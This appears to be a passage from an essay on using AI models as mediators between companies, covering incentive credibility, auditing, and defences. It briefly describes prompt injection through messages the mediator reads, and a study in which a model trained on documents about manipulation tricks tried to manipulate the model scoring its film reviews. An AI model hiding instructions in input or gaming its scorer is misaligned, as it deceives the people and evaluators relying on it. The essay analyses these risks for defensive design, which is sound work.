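Money matters again if the mediator uses incentives. In one of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two companies must choose the same message format, or each loses 2. If both use ordinary language, one earns 5 and the other 3. The mediator promises 8 to a company that uses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Ordinary language is then the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both use it and the mediator pays nothing. But this works only if the companies believe the mediator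 could pay. A mediator that makes the same offer to 5,000 pairs has promised up to 40,000. A rumour that it has no money could then undo all the agreements at once.

An AI mediator is easier to examine than human mediators like the managers of the Paris clearing house, because an auditor can copy it, give it an old deal with the two companies' names swapped, and see whether the answer changes. But the auditor needs a record of the deal, and that record contains the secrets the mediator was supposed to erase. Chiu calls this conflict between oversight and privacy an open problem. One compromise would be to encrypt the record and split the key between an auditor and a court, so that both would have to agree to open it.

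Users can manipulate a language model through the messages it has to read, which is the weakness with the least precedent. A trader who lies to a clearing house about his finances still can't change how it calculates margin by hiding a sentence in his order. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in their input, and people already exploit this. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

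Agents may also learn to manipulate an AI mediator without being asked. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on 120 invented documents that mentioned such tricks, then had it write film reviews for the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another model would score the reviews, and never when told that people would. The 4% isn't a natural rate, because the documents had taught the model the method, but agents that learn from the internet can read about the same tricks there.

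Running several copies of the mediator protects against a broken machine, but a message that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Using models from different companies helps somewhat, although they too tend to make the same mistakes. The models should each answer before seeing the others' answers. In research that Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive, hostile agent to a group debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

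Publishing the model would let users check that the service runs the version they agreed to. It would also let attackers practise on their own copy until they found a message that worked. Shumailov and colleagues give this as a reason an open model may not be better. Keeping the model secret makes such practice harder, but users then have to trust someone else's account of what the model is.
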